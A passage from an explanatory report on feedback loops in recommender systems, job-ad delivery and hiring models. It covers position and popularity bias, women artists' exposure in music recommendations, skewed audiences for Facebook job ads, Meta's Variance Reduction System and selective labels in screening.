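More recent systems update at similar speeds. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes SONA, a recommender that Yandex Music tested on smart speakers, where a stream of music starts without the user naming an artist, genre or mood. The system groups each user's plays and skips into sessions, turns the sessions into training examples and sends new weights to the live servers every 10 minutes. The median delay between a user's action and a live model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. The report's description of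 this update loop mentions no test that new weights must pass before they go live.

*Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes another live recommender that typically learns from events less than an hour old. *Memory Layer* (2026) reports cutting the delay between training and live use from about five minutes to about 20 seconds for one part of a recommendation model. A person could not review every version at this pace.

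SONA's training data depend heavily on earlier recommendations. Part of the model learns to copy the rankings of a larger teacher model, which Yandex refreshes every day. The teacher learns to rank only from tracks that a recommender served. A filter removes data produced by experimental models, which would otherwise create a feedback loop, but responses to the deployed recommender's own choices remain.

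### Position bias and its correction

Users look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so clicks reflect an item's position as well as its appeal. This effect is called position bias. Suppose a platform shows the same two videos in 1,000 sessions, and users click on each video 10% of the time when they see it. They always see the top slot but see the second slot only half the time. The clicks are:

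- top video: 1,000 × 1 × 0.10 = 100
- second video: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 50

A model that retrains on the raw clicks will rate the first video as twice as good as the second and keep it at the top, where it will again get twice as many clicks. This can happen even when the second video is more appealing. If users clicked on the second video 15% of the time when they saw it, it would get 75 clicks and still rank below the first. It would need a rate above 20% to overtake. Otherwise the ranking is stable, because retraining on the clicks it produces gives the same ranking again.

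Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, the method that Ensign and colleagues applied to patrols. They divide clicks by the chance that a user saw the item. In the example, 100/1 and 50/0.5 both equal 100, so the two videos come out equal. More generally, if users see slot k with probability pₖ and click on an item with probability r once they see it, then N sessions produce an average of

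N × pₖ × r

clicks. Dividing by pₖ leaves N × r, which no longer depends on the slot. The calculation uses only the items that users clicked on. This is an advantage because the absence of a click is ambiguous: the user may have disliked the item or never seen it.

The operator still needs to know pₖ. Joachims and colleagues estimate it with a small experiment that randomly swaps items from lower slots into the top one. If the same items get clicks in 10% of sessions at the top and 5% in the second slot, users see the second slot half as often. Only this ratio matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the order. Some users get a slightly worse list during the experiment, but the platform can return to its normal rankings afterward. The researchers found that the method tolerated a wide range of noise and estimation errors in artificial click data and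 substantially improved results on a working search engine.

The correction can still fail in several ways:

- **Items without exposure.** As with areas that never get a patrol, there is nothing to weight, so the platform needs some exploration.
- **Rarely seen slots.** If users see a slot only 1% of the time, each click there counts as 100. In 1,000 sessions, an item with a 10% click rate would get one click on average, but it could easily get none or three, so the estimate would jump between 0 and 300.
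- **Wrong estimates.** Suppose users see the second slot half the time but the operator believes they see it a quarter of the time. The second video's 50 clicks then count as 200, and it moves to the top. If the model retrains only on the latest data, the same error will reverse the order again in the next round.
- **Other influences on clicks.** The simplest version assumes that the chance of seeing an item depends only on its slot. In practice, users may also click on the top item because they trust the ranking, or they may see fewer slots on a phone than on a large screen.

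The correction also matters less for a stream such as Yandex's, which plays one track at a time. The larger gap in that stream's data is for tracks the system never plays.

### Popularity bias over many rounds

A recommender with thousands of items to choose from may mostly recommend a few popular ones, even to users with different tastes. This popularity bias can reinforce itself, because users choose from what they see and their choices make the same items look more popular in the next round of training. Outside researchers can rarely experiment on a large platform, so most study the process in simulations.

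Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Men were 72% of the users and gave 75% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender and produced a list of films for every user. They then picked films at random from each list, with higher-ranked films more likely to be picked, and added them to the user's profile with an artificial rating. They tested three algorithms. One recommended the most popular unseen films to everyone, one based its recommendations on users with similar ratings, and the third, BPR, learned to rank films from patterns in what users had rated.

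Under all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and fewer distinct films were recommended across all users. The mix of genres in women's and men's profiles became more similar, mainly because women's profiles moved towards the original average of all users, which men dominated. Women's profiles also moved further from their starting points than men's did.

Mansoury and colleagues explain the growth in popularity with a weighted average. Let P be the average popularity of the films in the data, D the number of ratings, K the number of new ratings in a round, and θ the amount by which the recommended films exceed P. After one round, the average becomes

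P + θ × K / (D + K)

Adding 100,000 new ratings to a million old ones raises the average by about 9% of θ, and the next recommendations start from this higher level. But the argument assumes that θ stays positive, meaning that recommendations are always more popular than the existing data. This need not be true of every algorithm. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) cites simulations in which some algorithms reinforced popularity bias over time and others reduced it.

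The result for women also depends on the assumption that simulated users choose by rank alone, so a woman who dislikes a film is as likely to pick it as one who would love it. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the simulation changes how the system represents people's tastes, not the tastes themselves. Women also started with fewer ratings, an average of about 144 each compared with 174 for men, so adding the same number of films would change their profiles more. This may explain part of the difference.

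In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated a feedback loop using listening data from the music service Last.fm. As the loop ran, most of the models they tested recommended a smaller share of music by artists from the user's own country. In the long run, the effect was worst for users from countries that were poorly represented in the data, such as Finland.

#### Does retraining make users more alike?

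Mansoury and colleagues retrained in every round, so their results do not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of recommendations in general. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, compared a model trained once with models that kept retraining. They simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items in each round, and averaged the results over ten runs.

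In the first version, users saw only new items for 50 rounds. The recommender then trained once and stayed fixed for another 50. In the second version, it first trained after ten rounds and then retrained in each of the remaining 90. The researchers tested four common types of recommender, plus one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had access to every user's true preferences.

Chaney and colleagues matched each user with the one the system considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two users who had each consumed ten items and had five in common would score 5/15, or 33%. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so they compared each score with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

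In the simulation, recommenders trained only once made users slightly too similar, but this effect soon faded. When trained repeatedly, all four common types of recommender made users more similar than the ideal recommender did. The gap grew over time without a matching gain in utility, which measures how much users benefit from what they consume. The users who benefited least were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

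The choice rule strongly favors items near the top of the ranking. Each simulated user multiplies an item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place must be 6.3 times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it. Chaney and colleagues state that their results held with other penalties for low rank. The two versions are harder to compare, because the first model learned from 50 rounds of data in one version and only ten in the other.

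The simulated users also know their own preferences very well, have fixed tastes, consume one item per round and never repeat an item. Music listeners often repeat tracks, though, and Yandex's engineers treat those repeats as useful information. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could both raise utility and reduce the excess similarity. This suggests that much of the problem comes from training on uncorrected data rather than from retraining itself.

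#### A group that leaves and a bias that disappears

Two simulations by Pagan and colleagues show how strongly the result depends on the type of loop. Both simulate a platform with a single item, such as a video, and 1,000 users in two groups. The model uses past clicks to predict each user's interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and recommends the item if the prediction is above 0.5.

The first simulation is a sampling loop, in which users who do not get the recommendation leave. A new user replaces each one, and the newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equals that group's current share of the platform. The first group starts with 496 members and an average interest in the item of 0.7, and the second starts with 504 members and an average interest of 0.3. After 10,000 steps, the second group has shrunk to 89 members, and its share then stays about the same.

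Most of this decline follows from the rule about who leaves. Interest within the second group has a standard deviation of 0.15, so only about 9% of its members are above 0.5, compared with about 91% of the first group. Even if newcomers came equally from both groups, about nine in ten of those who stayed would belong to the first. A platform with more than one video could offer the second group something else. The simulation is therefore most relevant to services that have little to offer a minority, such as one with few films in the minority's language.

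In the second simulation, both groups have the same average interest of 0.5, but the recorded interest of the second group starts 0.2 too low. The system keeps updating each user's record with their new clicks. After 50,000 steps, the average error is close to zero. This feature loop removes the bias because the new information is accurate. If position bias made the second group's clicks look too infrequent, the records could settle at the wrong value.

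Most of these simulations give users few ways to find things on their own. Real users also search, play songs from their own libraries and follow friends' suggestions. These choices, like residents' reports of crime, depend less on the system, so the loop should be weaker on a platform where people mostly search than on a smart speaker that chooses the next track.

### Women artists in music recommendations

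In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) studied exposure on music platforms from the artists' perspective. They began by interviewing nine musicians, two women and seven men, whose styles ranged from flamenco to hip-hop. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all wanted platforms to promote music by women. One suggested doing this gradually so that listeners would not dislike the recommendations and leave.

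The researchers then trained ALS, a widely used algorithm that looks for patterns in who listens to whom, on Last.fm listening records of about 112,000 users and 33,000 solo artists. They compared it with two simple alternatives, one that recommended the most popular artists to everyone and one that chose artists at random. They measured accuracy as the share of the ten recommended artists that appeared in listening records kept out of training.

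| Method | Women among recommended artists | Average place of first woman | Average place of first man | Accuracy of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 25.4% | 7.8 | 1.6 | 30.0% |
| Most popular | 32.4% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 9.2% |
| Random | 23.3% | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.1% |

An audit that checked only the share of recommendations going to women would miss the disparity in how ALS ranks them, since women made up 25.3% of what users already listened to and 25.4% of what ALS recommended. On average, the first woman appeared almost in eighth place, while the first man appeared in first or second. Part of this gap arises because there are fewer women in the data. Even a random list has its first woman in about fourth place, and ALS moves her down another three or four places.

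The table also shows that one recommender can have more popularity bias but less gender bias than another. Several women were near the top of the popularity list, so it gave women more exposure than ALS did. But it recommended only 336 different artists across all users, compared with 15,194 for ALS, and left out nearly all the women in the catalogue.

#### Re-ranking and retraining

To give women more exposure, Ferraro and colleagues moved every man down the list by a fixed number of places, λ. With λ = 7, the man in first place drops to eighth, and any woman who was among the first seven moves ahead of him. The first woman was in about eighth place on average, so this puts her roughly level with the first man.

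The researchers simulated 20 rounds. In each one, users played all ten recommended artists, the researchers added these plays to the data, and ALS retrained. With λ = 7, women's share of the recommendations rose to almost two percentage points above their share of the original listening. With λ = 20, it rose by more than six points. The feedback loop helped reduce the disparity it can otherwise preserve. As ALS learned from the new plays, it recommended more women by itself, so the re-ranking had to move fewer artists as the rounds went on.

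Re-ranking made the recommendations less accurate. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the average loss was 2.2% for λ = 5, 4.9% for λ = 7, 6.7% for λ = 10 and 15.0% for λ = 20. Ferraro and colleagues consider λ = 7 a good compromise. These figures come from listening records, so they do not show how listeners would react to the new lists.

The assumption that users play everything makes success much easier. If listeners skipped the unfamiliar artists, ALS would learn less from the intervention, or might even learn to recommend those artists less. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, tested this assumption with a larger set of Last.fm data and four kinds of simulated listener:

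- one who plays all ten recommended artists
- one who plays each artist with a 50% chance
- one who works down the list in the same way but may stop after any artist
- one who does the same but is 10% more likely to play men

Over five rounds of retraining, the choice of re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the type of listener did. Moving men down seven places worked best. Moving only the first woman to the top also worked better than FA*IR, a more elaborate algorithm that intervenes when women's share falls below a 50% target by more than chance would explain. Chance can explain even a large shortfall in a short list, which may be why FA*IR did less well.

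*It's Not You, It's Me* also found that the simulated loop preserved an existing disparity more than it amplified it, which gives little support to the idea that the gap must keep growing. Without re-ranking, women's exposure stayed low but changed little from round to round, and BPR's results fluctuated without a clear trend. However, the simulation tested a fairly narrow range of listener behavior. All four types of listener chose only from the ten recommended artists, and a 10% preference for men is mild.

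### Evidence from live platforms

*Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020) analysed 30 days of Spotify streams from April 2020. Women and mixed-gender groups accounted for 21.75% of the streams that users chose themselves, through a search or their own library, and 23.55% of those that came from recommendations. These figures do not show recommendations reducing women's share of listening. The recommended streams include those from playlists made by human editors as well as by algorithms.

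This comparison does not show what caused the difference. Gender shares vary greatly by genre, with songs performed only by men making up 95% of rap and hip-hop streams but only about 60% of pop streams. If people use recommended playlists more for pop, women's share of streams from those playlists would be higher whatever the algorithm did. The system can also influence users' own choices, because someone may save a recommended song to their library and play it later.

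Epps-Darling and colleagues also studied 200,000 paying users in the United States over 28 days in 2018. Users who heard more women in algorithmic playlists also tended to play more women on their own. The association was stronger among male users than female users, and stronger among users under 30 than those over 45. A statistical model that included the users' age, gender and favourite genre explained about 37% of the variation in how much they chose to listen to women.

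*It's Not You, It's Me* cites this study as showing that recommending more women artists led people to choose their music more often. The study cannot establish that, because the researchers did not change anyone's recommendations. The algorithm learns from what people choose to play, so someone who already likes women artists will get more of them in their playlists. Both effects may be present, and either would produce the same association.

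Women's low share may also begin before an algorithm ranks anyone. In a hand-labelled sample of artists, Epps-Darling and colleagues found more women and mixed groups at low levels of popularity than in the middle. Solo women were better represented again among the superstars. They also cite an earlier study of Spotify that found too little evidence to blame the platform for women's low share of streams, and found that some playlists favoured women.

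An experiment that assigns rankings to users at random can separate a ranking's effect from users' own tastes. The *Sona Technical Report* describes a recent example, a live test of SONA. SONA replaced a system that used more than 15 programs to find candidate tracks and further models to rank them. Users with SONA listened for 6.3% longer and gave 11.4% more likes than users who kept the old system, and the number of active users was 4.5% higher.

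The ranking therefore changed how people behaved and the data available for later training, which supports one link in the feedback loop. But total listening time and likes do not show which artists gained or lost exposure, and the test compared two different systems rather than one system with and without retraining.

Few studies examine recommender bias on live platforms. The 2023 survey of popularity bias describes an audit of YouTube as one of the few to study the problem outside the laboratory. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews 24 studies of possible remedies and estimates that requiring a live or simulated evaluation excluded around 90% of studies. Other studies usually test a correction once on a fixed set of past data, which cannot show what happens after users respond and the model retrains.

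To measure the whole feedback loop, a platform could randomly divide its users into groups, give each group a model trained only on that group's data, and compare artists' exposure after many rounds of retraining. An ordinary live test does not separate the data this way. At Yandex, for example, candidate models train on the same stream of user events as the deployed model, so they learn partly from responses to rankings they did not produce.

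## Job advertising: delivery systems that learn who clicks

An employer who buys a job ad on a social media platform chooses an audience and a budget, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad. Like a music recommender, the platform learns from clicks on things it chose to show. It also weighs how much each advertiser will pay. An ad aimed at everyone can reach mostly men or mostly women because of the platform's predictions about who will click, the price of showing ads to each group, or both.

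On Facebook, delivery works roughly like this:

1. The employer supplies the text, image and link, and chooses an objective, such as getting clicks or reaching as many people as possible.
2. Each time someone in the target audience uses the site, the platform runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person.
3. For each ad, it predicts how likely the person is to click or take whatever other action the advertiser wants. It usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.
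4. The ad with the highest total value wins and appears on the person's screen.
5. The platform records the response and uses it to decide who should see this ad and later ones.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses for the auction:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

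Suppose an employer bids $2 per click and the quality score plays no role. If the platform predicts that 1.1% of men and 0.9% of women will click, showing the ad is worth 2.2 cents for a man and 1.8 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything between 1 and 3 cents, the job ad wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in predicted click rates therefore produces a difference of 20 points in how often the ad is shown. In practice the platform predicts clicks for each person, but the interests and past clicks it relies on can act as proxies for sex.

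### How a small difference can last

If men do click slightly more often, the prediction is correct and retraining will confirm it. The 60/40 split is then stable, even though 9 women would click for every 11 men if equal numbers saw the ad.

The difference may also be due to chance. Suppose women and men are equally likely to click, at 1%, and the platform starts by showing the ad to 500 of each. It should get about five clicks from each group, but about 12% of the time it will get two or fewer from the women. If it gets two, it estimates a rate of 0.4%, which makes the ad worth only 0.8 cents for women. The ad then loses every auction for them, so the platform collects no more data to correct the estimate. If the early clicks had instead overstated women's interest, the platform would have kept showing them the ad and soon corrected the error.

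This loop arises because the system stops showing the ad to people who seem uninterested, and so stops collecting data on them. In the urn model of policing, recorded crime rises simply because officers visit more often. Showing an ad more often does not in itself raise its click rate.

A large platform would normally judge a new ad using responses to earlier ads as well as the ad's own 500 views, so an unlucky start matters less and the historical data matters more. If earlier ads for similar jobs went mainly to men, the platform has less evidence about how women respond to them.

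### Arrest records beside Black-identifying names

Some of the earliest evidence of racial differences in ad delivery came from search engines. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) compiled 63 first names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies, then looked for real people with those names. She searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google ads. Many searches brought up an ad from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of the ads were neutral, while others suggested the person had been arrested, which could hurt someone whose name an employer looked up.

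Names given mainly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, produced ads suggesting an arrest in 81–86% of searches on one site and 92–95% on the other. For mostly white names, such as Geoffrey and Emma, the figures were 23–29% and 0–60%. One exception was Dustin, a mostly white name that produced such ads in 81% of searches on the first site and 100% on the second. On the site with more ads, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

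Instant Checkmate, the advertiser, says it gave Google the same ad texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, the difference arose during delivery, not from the advertiser's choice of texts, and learning from clicks could explain it. Suppose Google begins by showing the neutral and arrest versions equally often. The advertiser pays only for clicks, so Google earns more from the version that gets more of them. If people click on the arrest version slightly more often when the name sounds Black, the system will learn to show it more often beside those names. The public's prejudice would then determine which version appears, even if no one at either company intended it.

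Sweeney's searches show the pattern but not its cause. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that her method could not separate the algorithm's role from the effects of other advertisers or users' activity.

### Identical targeting, different audiences

A researcher who buys the ads can control more of these factors. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. In their main test of job ads, they advertised 11 kinds of work, with five images for each. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same audience and bidding strategy, and linked to real job listings.

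Facebook reported the sex of the people an ad reached but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to build an audience with white members from one set of regions and Black members from another, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. About 10% of the ads went to people outside these regions, whose race was unknown.

Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Janitor ads reached an audience that was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. All the ads faced the same competition for the same people, so competition from other advertisers cannot by itself explain these differences, and the content of the ads must have affected delivery. The study covered only the researchers' own ads, so its percentages may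 not apply to lumber or taxi ads in general.

Ali and colleagues also looked at when the skew appeared. They ran one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. Without images, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. With images, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female, and the difference was present from the start of delivery. When they swapped the images after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although women's and men's click rates had not changed significantly.

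In another test, they made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. When the ads targeted all US users, those with stereotypically masculine pictures reached about 58% men and those with feminine pictures about 44%. The invisible pictures produced about the same audiences as the visible ones. Facebook was evidently classifying the images automatically and using the results to choose audiences.

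In these tests, Facebook already had different predictions for the ads before anyone responded. This counts against the idea that each ad begins with a balanced audience and drifts as clicks come in. The predictions may have come from responses to earlier ads, in which case the feedback loop would run from one campaign to the next, but the experiment did not cover how Facebook had trained its models.

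### The price of women's attention

The main rival explanation does not require the system to have learned a bias about jobs. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker advertised careers in science and technology on Facebook and found that more men than women saw the ads, although the targeting was neutral. According to Ali and colleagues, women who saw an ad were more likely than men to click on it. A system that favored the people most likely to click should therefore have shown the ads to more women.

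Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that ads cost more to show to women because women click on ads and buy things more often, so other advertisers compete harder for them. A science-careers ad with an ordinary bid then loses more of the auctions for women. Suppose the job ad is worth 2 cents for everyone, while the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth any amount from 1 to 3 cents for men and from 1.5 to 3.5 cents for women. The job ad wins 50% of the auctions for men but only 25% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions, women make up a third of its audience, even though the platform predicts the same response to the job ad from both sexes.

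If this explanation is right, a bigger budget should raise the share of women in the audience, because the platform can bid more. In the example, an ad worth 4 cents would win every auction and reach both groups equally. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad with daily budgets of $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when they targeted all US users and −0.73 with smaller audiences. An employer that spends less on a job ad could therefore reach an audience with a smaller share of women.

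Price and learning interact, however. A rival ad's value depends partly on the response the platform predicts. If the platform learns that women respond well to cosmetics ads, those ads become harder to beat, and a job ad loses more auctions to reach women. A skew caused by price can then affect later training, because the platform records fewer responses from women to that kind of job.

### Comparing jobs with similar qualifications

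A platform might defend showing a job ad to more men than women by arguing that more men are qualified. US employment law allows preferences based on genuine job requirements, but it is unclear whether that law applies to advertising platforms. In February 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this defence with pairs of jobs that required similar skills but had different proportions of women in their workforces. They ran ads for both jobs in each pair at the same time for the same audience, and repeated each test with three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

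| Job | Employer with more women | Employer with fewer women | Significant gap on Facebook | Significant gap on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | Domino's (2% of drivers) | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery stores) | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

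On Facebook, the ad for the company with the larger share of women in its workforce always reached the larger share of women. For example, women made up more of the audience for the Instacart ad than for the Domino's ad. Advertisers pay more to reach women, but this affected both ads equally, so it cannot explain the difference. Qualifications cannot explain it either, if the jobs really were comparable. But women may have been more interested in working for one company than the other, so the test cannot show whether Facebook's predictions were wrong.

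The LinkedIn result is encouraging but less certain. The one significant gap was close to the threshold, and nine tests at the 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The samples were also small, because the researchers inferred recipients' sex from their location, which LinkedIn often hid. In one of the driver runs, women made up 54.5% of the identifiable audience for Instacart and 49.2% for Domino's. The two ads had only 900 identifiable views in total, so a gap of five points could easily be chance. The tests might therefore have missed a modest skew on LinkedIn.

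The researchers had asked the platforms to show these ads to people likely to apply or take another action. They then repeated the Facebook tests with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but for each kind of job at least two of the three runs still showed a significant difference. An employer can apparently reduce the skew by choosing this objective, but not reliably remove it.

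### Separating price, prediction and retraining

Varying the budget for the same ad can reveal the effect of price, and running different ads at the same time for the same audience can reveal the effect of the platform's predictions. Neither comparison shows how much of the skew comes from retraining on earlier deliveries, and none of the four studies isolates that effect. The 2021 audit tried to avoid it by generally using new audiences for each test, so that Facebook and LinkedIn could not apply what they had learned from the previous one.

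A platform could test retraining directly by randomly assigning similar job ads to two models, one that stays fixed and one that keeps learning from responses to the ads it delivers. If prices and content were the same for both, a growing difference between the models' audiences would show the effect of retraining. An outside researcher could run the same pair of ads every month and check whether the difference between their audiences grew, but a change in the platform's software could also cause this.

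Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could turn off optimisation for some ads and show those ads to a random sample of the target audience. This would remove the skew caused by predictions and also work as exploration. Advertisers would probably get fewer clicks for their money, and women could still be harder to reach unless the platform ignored price as well.

### The Meta settlement and the Variance Reduction System

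In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing ads, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics to decide who saw the ads. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing law, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. The settlement covered only housing, but in July 2023 Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* announced plans to extend the system to job and credit ads later that year. Meta now applies it to both voluntarily.

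The VRS compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. It first looks at everyone in the target audience who has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms, and calculates each group's share of all the ad views in the past 30 days. It then calculates each group's share of the views of this particular ad. For sex, the variance is

½ × (|target share of women − actual share| + |target share of men − actual share|)

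If the target is 50/50 and the ad's views split 60/40, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, so a tenth of the views would have to move from one group to the other to meet the target. Meta uses the sex that people state on their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

While the ad runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the variance from the target and raises or lowers the bids to reduce it, which creates a corrective feedback loop. The component that chooses the direction has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person, but does not receive the person's sex or race.

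The system can reach its target without helping anyone, which lawyers and economists call levelling down. In the earlier example, the job ad was worth 2.2 cents for men and 1.8 cents for women. Raising the bid for women by 22% would make the values equal, and the ad would win 60% of the auctions for both groups. Lowering the bid for men by 18% would also make them equal, but the ad would win only 40% for both. Either change would reduce the variance to zero, but the second would not show the job to any more women.

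#### Reported results

The settlement required the variance to stay below 10% and 5% for set shares of housing ads. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these figures for ads with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

| Variance | Required share of ads | Reported share |
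|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. For their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of ads, running the same ad with and without the VRS. They switched the VRS on by labelling an ad as housing. Meta requires that label on real housing ads, so they used ads for other things, such as golf and education, which could also run without it.

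In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The VRS had less to correct for sex, because the variance without it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 cases. The researchers did not know Meta's target shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that used the VRS, which may make the system look somewhat more accurate than it is.

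But on average, ads with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. A hair-product ad that normally went mostly to Black women showed signs of levelling down. In four of six comparisons, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. The paired ads had separate audiences, so differences in competition could explain some of this. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost less. The higher cost therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from making delivery fairer.

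There is much less evidence for job ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the VRS. This suggests that Meta applies a looser standard where the settlement does not bind it. But the test used one ad, which did not advertise a job, and measured only race, so it cannot show how well the VRS balances women and men in the audiences of real job ads.

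#### Problems with the targets

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) uses the same evaluation to criticise the settlement's terms. The variance counts views instead of people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of its size. Imana and colleagues illustrated this problem with about 33,000 political ads from 2024. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of them, as the 10% target for race would allow, almost 79% of all views would be exempt. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta has done this.

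Ebadolahi also argues that the target should not depend on past ad delivery. The VRS bases its target on the ads people saw in the previous month, so if women see fewer ads overall, their target share falls too. The system could then correct the delivery of an individual job ad while preserving an imbalance across the platform.

When the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a set of rules for advertisers updated in May 2026, still forbids employers in the United States, Canada and Europe to target job ads by sex, and generally by age, but it does not mention the VRS. Meta's use of the VRS for job ads was voluntary, so employers and job seekers have little assurance that it will continue after oversight ends.

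### Findings in the Netherlands and France

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads on Facebook, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantaged one sex without adequate justification. The Dutch women's rights foundation Clara Wichmann and the campaign group Global Witness requested the assessment, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Dotto (2025) reported for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the institute found the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women.

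France's equality watchdog, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion later that year. It ruled that Facebook's delivery system discriminated by showing some jobs disproportionately to men and others to women, according to RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm*, an entry in an unofficial database of AI incidents.

Findings of this kind concern the outcome and its justification, so they do not show whether prices, predictions or retraining produced the skew, but they are consistent with the earlier experiments. According to the 2021 audit, the organisation AlgorithmWatch had already replicated the results of Ali and colleagues with European audiences.

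Meta's account has changed over the years. In an earlier American lawsuit, the company argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". When it introduced the VRS, it acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad even if the advertiser didn't target by sex, age or postcode. Ali and colleagues point out that restricting targeting may even give the delivery system more influence, because a broader audience leaves the platform more people to choose from.

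## Hiring: what a screening model never learns about the people it rejects

When people see a job ad and apply, a second model often scores their applications to help the employer decide whom to interview. The employer later learns how the interviewed applicants did, and perhaps how well its hires do their jobs, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases that a person or a system selected.

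Police patrol records, lenders' repayment records and court records have the same gap. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a court can see whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge released them beforehand. The gap affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

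### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose an employer receives applications from two groups, A and B, and 30% of the applicants in each group would succeed if interviewed. The employer interviews everyone from a group whose estimated success rate is at least 20%. It starts with 200 past interviews from A, of which 60 were successful, and ten from B, of which one was, so it estimates success rates of 30% for A and 10% for B. This gap can arise without prejudice, because ten interviews with a true success rate of 30% produce at most one success about 15% of the time.

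If 100 people from each group apply every month and the model retrains each time, after a year the employer has 1,400 interviews from A and still only ten from B. The estimate for A is now very precise, but the estimate for B is still 10%. More retraining won't change the estimate for B, and a test on past interviews won't reveal the error. As with job ads, new interviews would have corrected an estimate that was too high.

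Fifty interviews with applicants from B would probably be enough to correct the mistake. They would add about 15 successes, bringing the total to 16 out of 60, or 27%, which is above the cut-off.

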